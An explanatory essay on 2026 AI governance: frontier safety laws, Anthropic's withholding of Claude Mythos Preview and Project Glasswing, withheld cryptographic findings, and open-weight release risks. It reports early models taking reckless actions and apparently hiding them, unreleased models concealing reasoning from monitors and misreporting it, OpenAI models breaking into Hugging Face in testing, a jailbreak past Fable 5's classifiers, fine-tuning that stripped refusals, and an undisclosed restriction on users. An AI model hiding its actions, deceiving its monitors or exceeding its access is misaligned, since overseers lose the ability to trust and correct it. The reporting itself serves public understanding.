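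California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. GovAI notes that this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. A company that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a business of this size. However, the law does not require the framework to be strict, and a company may weaken its own if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

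The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send the European Commission a report on each such model, but they do not need its approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, but only within the EU, and it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

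The legal requirements have already lengthened one company's list of risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), separate from its existing framework, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The risks in the new document include harmful manipulation, which is close to the subject OpenAI had dropped from its existing framework a year earlier.

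Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want more outside control. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In October 2026 OpenAI called on governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. A company risks little by asking for rules that do not yet exist, but the request is consistent with the reasons both give for their competitor clauses, because no developer would fall behind by meeting a standard that every developer had to meet.

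## The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at attacking software. The dangers of GPT-2 had been mostly hypothetical, whereas Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders in April 2026. Nine weeks later, it released a successor to the public with filters on its most dangerous skills.

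### From training to the April announcement

Anthropic saw early in training that the model was likely to be unusually capable. According to the system card, it therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

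The review missed some problems. In testing and initial internal use, early versions occasionally took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found problems in its own safety processes after staff had started using the model. It judged the final version to be its best-behaved model so far, but also the one whose misbehaviour posed the greatest risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people tend to supervise it less closely.

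Staff also learned that the model could, without human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build working attacks on them. Anthropic concluded that a general release would help attackers as well as defenders. On 7 April it announced that it would give the model only to a group of partners, for defensive work. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

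### Test results

Mythos Preview was too strong for some of the standard tests to measure its ability. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, it solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of each. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model.

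A more demanding test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 had earlier turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In the new test, Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and exploited four different ones, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Anthropic ran the test without some of the browser's other defences, so the results overstate the danger to an ordinary Firefox user, but they are still good evidence of a large gap between the two models.

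Outside testers tested an early version of Mythos Preview by having it attack simulated computer networks. It was the first leading model to complete a corporate network attack that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

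Anthropic reported further outside results in its May update on the project. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. XBOW, an independent security company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" at attacking websites. The model also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new academic tests of how well models build attacks, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

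### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the defensive programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed eleven other organisations at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners had access in the first weeks, and their terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic monitored this work with classifiers that looked for three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are risky but have some legitimate uses, such as building an attack on a known flaw; and those that are usually harmless, such as searching for flaws. The classifiers blocked none of these, so the main protection was the choice of partners.

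On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements to get access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals looser limits on its public models. The combined programme has the three tiers of access described earlier, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

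### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners found flaws much faster than before. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not give a total for the flaws the partners had repaired.

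The record is more complete for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures for 22 May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November. The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

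| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

People could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check how serious it is, write a report and design a repair, which for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic also pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw and that most of the reports were recent. That was a fair explanation for the backlog in May, but it cannot account for all of the backlog in November.

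Some reports were wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they checked, but Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without that check. Claude also overstated the severity of many flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws.

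Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has been the most persistent critic of Anthropic's numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which is more detailed than the dashboard. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217, so *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was wrong to report that count as the result of the whole project. The dashboard's total for open-source software is also nearly three times as high as VulnCheck's count.

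Garrity's complaint about the records is stronger. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, which may explain part of the difference, but outsiders have no good way to reconcile the two. Even by the dashboard's count, Anthropic's models were finding possible flaws far faster than maintainers were fixing them.

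### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview in some respects, but they have different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they detect, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity restrictions but without the biology and chemistry ones.

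This arrangement lets a developer allow some uses of a model and block others, at least roughly. The owner of an ammonia plant cannot control what buyers do with the ammonia, but the developer of a hosted model can check each request before the model answers it. The arrangement works only while the developer keeps control of the weights, and it requires some surveillance. Anthropic began retaining all customer traffic with these models for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

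Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions with Fable 5 involved no switch to the weaker model. Most people never noticed the classifiers that triggered the switch, but biologists lost the new model for most of their work. Anthropic later wrote that it had known the classifiers would block many legitimate questions. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because broad restrictions let it release the model sooner for everyone else.

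Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early tests, Fable 5.2, a November version, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considered its safeguards just as strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If Anthropic is right that these changes were safe, most of the biology requests it blocked in June were harmless.

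Fable 5 at first did not tell users that it was limiting its help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. A hidden limit on help with building competing models is harder to defend than a hidden limit on help with cyberattacks, because it also protects Anthropic's business.

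### The government's order

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce an attack.

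Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

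The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The government first let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the order on 30 June. Both models returned the next day.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocking one fairly minor jailbreak therefore made the model less useful to many uninvolved users.

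### What nine weeks achieved

Defenders made some useful repairs during the delay between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Besides Mozilla's 271 repairs, they fixed a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. But by 22 May, less than three weeks before the delay ended, maintainers of open-source software had fixed fewer than 100 of the reported flaws, and a fix protects only the people who install it. The delay lasted nine weeks, which is shorter than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to repair a single flaw.

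The delay also gave Anthropic time to build its classifiers. On 2 June it still said that nobody had good enough safeguards for a general release, and a week later it released Fable 5. The company had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it went ahead with strong but imprecise ones. These blocked nearly all advanced cybersecurity help, along with a good deal of harmless work, and left the rest of the model available.

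Anthropic therefore continued to withhold the dangerous skills after 9 June. Vetted defenders still had better tools than Anthropic's other customers, and maintainers kept making repairs. Defenders' advantage over attackers depended more on when other developers offered similar skills with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted less than five months from the April announcement of Mythos Preview, and much less on some tasks. GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available when Fable 5 came out, matched Mythos Preview on some cybersecurity benchmarks. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one within three months. Its Astra model, released on 3 September, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview had led in May.

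It is harder to say when open-weight models reached the same level. The security leaders who protested in June argued in their letter that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was filling the gap left by Fable 5. Zhipu is known for publishing its models' weights, which no government order can recall. The letter is not evidence that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos Preview, though, because defenders who have lost their best tool may turn to a weaker one.

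Withholding the model from April to June was probably worthwhile, though it achieved less than the number of discovered flaws suggests. The public went nine weeks without a better general-purpose model, but in that time the makers of some very widely used software repaired hundreds of flaws before the next models arrived. Nobody can measure how many attacks this prevented.

### Publicity and private power

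The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He complained that the press had uncritically accepted that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, which he said was untrue. He also complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

Most of the tests measured whether a model could build an attack or break into a network, rather than find flaws, so the results do not really contradict him about finding flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on those tests in the spring. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Over three weeks that spring, companies used one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Some of the improvement in security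 could therefore have happened without Mythos Preview.

Anthropic defends its secrecy on the reasonable ground that publishing the details of a flaw before people have installed the repair would help attackers. In the meantime, the ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that the company did not invent or alter it. But a fingerprint does not show whether a flaw is serious, and readers had to rely on the company's own assessment until maintainers began to publish their ratings.

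VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. It found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This could mean either that Anthropic exaggerated the threat or that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the project's purpose.

The project brought Anthropic good publicity, but the company lost sales by not releasing its best model. It still used the model internally. In a staff survey, technical employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although Anthropic calculated that its research as a whole sped up by less than a factor of two.

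A more serious objection is that Anthropic decided which organisations to protect first. The launch partners were mostly big American technology companies, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Smaller competitors with equally vulnerable software had to wait, as did most organisations outside the United States.

The best reply is that these companies make software that everyone else uses. A repair to a browser or an operating system protects a small clinic in another country as soon as the clinic installs the update. The June expansion also added some of the industries and countries missing from the first group. The reply is weaker for organisations that run their own specialised software, which Apple and Microsoft were not going to repair.

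Government control would not necessarily have been fairer or more careful. The June order discriminated by nationality and cut off defenders, and according to Anthropic, it was based on verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could also have determined who received Mythos Preview first, but none existed in April.

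### Models that may never be released

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release the next models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could ever be safe for the public. Some wanted to keep these models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

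The argument for withholding Mythos Preview was mainly about misuse by people, whereas the employees were more worried about what the models themselves might do. Mills's sources described unreleased models as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave misleading accounts of it. Limiting access to trusted partners does little about that problem, because the model can misbehave for a trusted user too.

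Keeping a model inside the company would prevent outsiders from misusing it, unless someone stole the weights. The public could still benefit from its results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can read the proof. Mills reports a proposal to extend these benefits by offering outsiders products for science, mathematics and business while keeping the most capable models inside. But a few companies would then have abilities that nobody else could use or examine, and some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

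Unreleased models have also already done harm. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and early versions of Mythos Preview behaved recklessly before any customer had access. Asked about the debate, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

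## The withheld cryptographic findings

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026, and the companies had to decide how to handle the discovery. A developer can put filters around a hosted model, but it cannot control a mathematical result once outsiders have read it. The companies and the US government announced that the weaknesses existed but kept nearly all other details secret.

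### Problems that nobody has proved hard

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never shared a password communicate privately over a line that anyone can tap. Each user has a public key to give away and a private key to keep. The two are linked by a calculation that is easy in one direction and seems to be extremely hard in the other. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the easy direction is multiplying two prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and ordinary computers have no publicly known way to do the same for the 600-digit numbers that RSA commonly uses. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different problem of this kind. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End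 Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might succeed.

Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. No such machine exists yet, but cryptographers have prepared for one by developing post-quantum cryptography. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems they think even a quantum computer could not solve. Many of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to them (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*).

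### The announcements of December 2026

From the start, a separate discovery caused confusion about the secret findings. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical quantum attack against certain lattice problems, which underlie some of the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack interesting but impractical. The secret findings were unrelated and concerned older cryptography that is already in use.

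On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, advised the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices issued a calmer joint statement. Eight technology companies backed the call to switch. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among them, but the two did not publicly confirm that the discoveries were theirs until three days later.

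Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the threat on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery "new" and "valid". Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack needed a quantum computer. Later that day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

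In their joint statement, published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics and affect some cryptography in use | Which algorithms they affect, and how badly |
| The discovery | Researchers at the two companies made it separately "in recent months" | The methods and the exact dates |
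| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public | What an attacker would need |

They were most open about the remedy, which is for organisations to switch to NIST's post-quantum standards. These rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The NSA advised organisations to list every use of the older cryptography, assess the risks, and start with the equipment that is hardest to change.

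### Why the companies disclosed only part

Defenders needed the warning because they have to replace a mathematically weak algorithm, rather than patch it, in every program and device that uses it. A connection works only if both ends support the new algorithm. Some devices check updates with an algorithm built into their hardware, and the owner may have to buy a new device to change it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to migrate before they moved up their schedules.

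Waiting to switch also does a kind of harm that waiting to fix an ordinary software flaw does not. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Switching next year will protect later messages, but not those already recorded. For the same reason, keeping the method secret remains useful even after everyone has switched.

The companies withheld the details because even a hint can help another laboratory find the same weakness. Many cryptographic systems are in use, and each can be attacked in many possible ways, so knowing which one is weak would save a rival a lot of searching. The date of the discovery is also a clue, because it shows roughly how capable a model has to be to find the weakness. Defenders lose less from not knowing which system is weak, since they are advised to replace all the older public-key systems anyway. But an organisation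 that can replace only some of them this year would like to know which to replace first.

Such advice is hard to give without hinting at what is being withheld. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the NSA's guidance of 2 December, which told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the guidance singled out and inferred that someone may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. Soviet scientists had similarly inferred from names missing from the journals that the Americans took fission seriously. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects Valsorda's guess and others. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and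 elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that a standard curve called P-256 was broken.

None of these guesses has official confirmation, and a "broken" curve may still be impractical to attack. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 200 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Everything the companies have said would fit either a finding of that kind or a more serious one.

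The findings probably cannot be kept secret until the migration is finished, since some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the companies may have gained a few months, which could be enough to protect their own most critical systems but not those of most other organisations.

### Mixed messages and falling prices

Officials described the threat differently. The NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The three US offices said in their joint statement the same day that recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The British prime minister's office called the risk serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption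 threat* (2026).

These descriptions are compatible. The NSA was addressing people who guard secrets for decades and buy equipment that stays in service for years, so a weakness that attackers might exploit in 2032 already matters to them, though much less to someone buying shoes online. However, the phrase "immediate and widespread" does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, and readers could not tell whether the officials had chosen it for that reason.

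Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value and Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, lost 15 per cent. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, so an effective attack on the relevant curve would let a thief spend other people's bitcoin. The joint statement could not reassure investors much because it left open whether elliptic curves were affected. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 when the statement came out but had fallen back by mid-afternoon.

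Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaos of the first warnings. Its title comes from a US official who also told people they did not need to hoard food. Much of this alarm arose because the authorities disclosed only part of what they knew. Prices might have held if they had said nothing, but few organisations would have hurried to replace their cryptography. Naming the algorithms could have reassured investors in unaffected systems.

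### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, thinks the companies should keep making such discoveries but be careful about publishing them. In her Fortune essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports responsible disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time. But she argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after it has survived determined attempts to break it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would therefore leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses while defenders learned of them later. Goldwasser acknowledges in the essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

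Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, but both are American and have models of similar strength, so this is weaker evidence about laboratories abroad. Looking for attacks also carries a risk, because each new one a company discovers is another secret it has to protect from spies and careless employees. This is a good reason to restrict who does the work and how they store the results, but it justifies stopping only if nobody else is likely to find the same attacks soon.

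Anthropic and OpenAI had a practical reason for citing Goldwasser's argument in their statement. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, revealed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

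OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Szilard's plan failed in 1939 because of a French refusal, which shows how little it takes to end such a monopoly. The companies did agree to one restriction, and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

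### Who should hold the secret

Soghoian's larger objection is to leaving the decision with the companies and the NSA. The agency is responsible for both protecting American communications and spying on foreign ones, and a weakness that endangers American communications also helps it spy. Outsiders cannot tell whether it already knew of these weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet in order to exploit them, organisations lost years in which they could have switched without rushing, and a rushed change may now cause other failures. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA did not already know, although his agency got its information from the Americans.

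The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to help make the decision. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so the people best able to correct a false rumour cannot do so. One of Reuters' sources also warned that the government might classify foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

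British officials and Cloudflare had also received briefings, so somewhat more than two companies and one government knew of the findings. These briefings resemble the trusted access that Anthropic gave defenders with Claude Mythos Preview, except that the companies and the government have not published who received the information or how they chose the recipients. Independent cryptographers could have checked how serious the findings were without publishing the method. Their verdict would have been more credible than reassurance from companies assessing their own discovery and an agency with an interest in secrecy.

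### The NSA's review of academic papers

The NSA had previously asked for a first look at cryptographic research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, and academics soon took up a subject that had largely belonged to government agencies. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting such work at an international conference might violate arms export laws. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on patent applications by two inventors, one of them George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted both orders after protests.

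Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an arrangement that researchers would accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed a Public Cryptography Study Group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. If the agency thought a paper dangerous, it could ask the author to change, delay or withdraw it, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to an advisory committee, but would be free to publish regardless of the committee's conclusion. Hellman supported the plan. Davida, also a member of the group, dissented because he thought that any such restraint would damage the research.

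Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which objected to only a few. The system could not bind foreigners or Americans who ignored it, and it became less important as the field grew. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new methods of encryption. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the methods appeared at a conference the next year.

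The case for secrecy was weaker then than it is now. The NSA worried largely that good encryption would spread and make its eavesdropping harder, so withholding a paper could deprive banks and ordinary people of protection. The findings of 2026 are ways to break encryption, so a delay in publishing them gives the same people time to defend themselves.

The agency also has an easier task at home. In 1981 it needed the cooperation of professors at many universities who had no obligation to it, whereas three companies paused their work in 2026 because it asked. The proposals Reuters described offer the companies' researchers fewer protections than Inman's plan did, with neither an advisory committee nor an eventual right to publish. The NSA's position abroad is no better than in 1981, because laboratories in other countries can still publish whatever they find.

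## Open-weight releases

Laboratories abroad can publish whole models as well as mathematical results, and Chinese companies regularly do. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 and then published its weights. According to Forkast, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a fast connection can copy them in a few hours, whereas BASF's imitators needed years to get their own ammonia processes working.

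No one can recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. The government order and the extra filter that followed the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak in June would have had no effect on a downloaded copy of K3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers of open models are under great pressure to get their decisions right before release.

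Users of open weights can also train away a model's safeguards, but this was hardly necessary with K3. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that K3 helped them build attacks without objecting, although it was far worse at building them than the leading American models.

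### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, almost six years after it released the full GPT-2. Before deciding to do so, it tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates are weak evidence of how a version retrained to cause harm would behave.

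OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. They made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused and had extra training in either biology or hacking, and kept those versions private. They then compared these versions with three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold.

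In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open model, though on several tests the difference was small or within the margin of error.

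The extra training in hacking helped very little. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with security.

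OpenAI's case for release relied on marginal risk, which the company weighed more heavily than in earlier decisions because it would have no useful way to intervene after release. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

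This conclusion was reasonable for August 2025. The researchers had altered only gpt-oss, so they compared its worst-case behaviour with the ordinary behaviour of competing models, which if anything exaggerated the added risk. But published weights stay available while training methods and tools improve, so an attacker in 2027 may get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The margin below the High threshold in biology may not have been large either, since OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

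The reasoning also depends on what other companies have released. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had kept their models closed, gpt-oss would have added much more to what was openly available. Small additions can accumulate, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

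Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by changing what the model learned. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Moonshot released it through its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

During development, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the resulting model with a version trained with both included.

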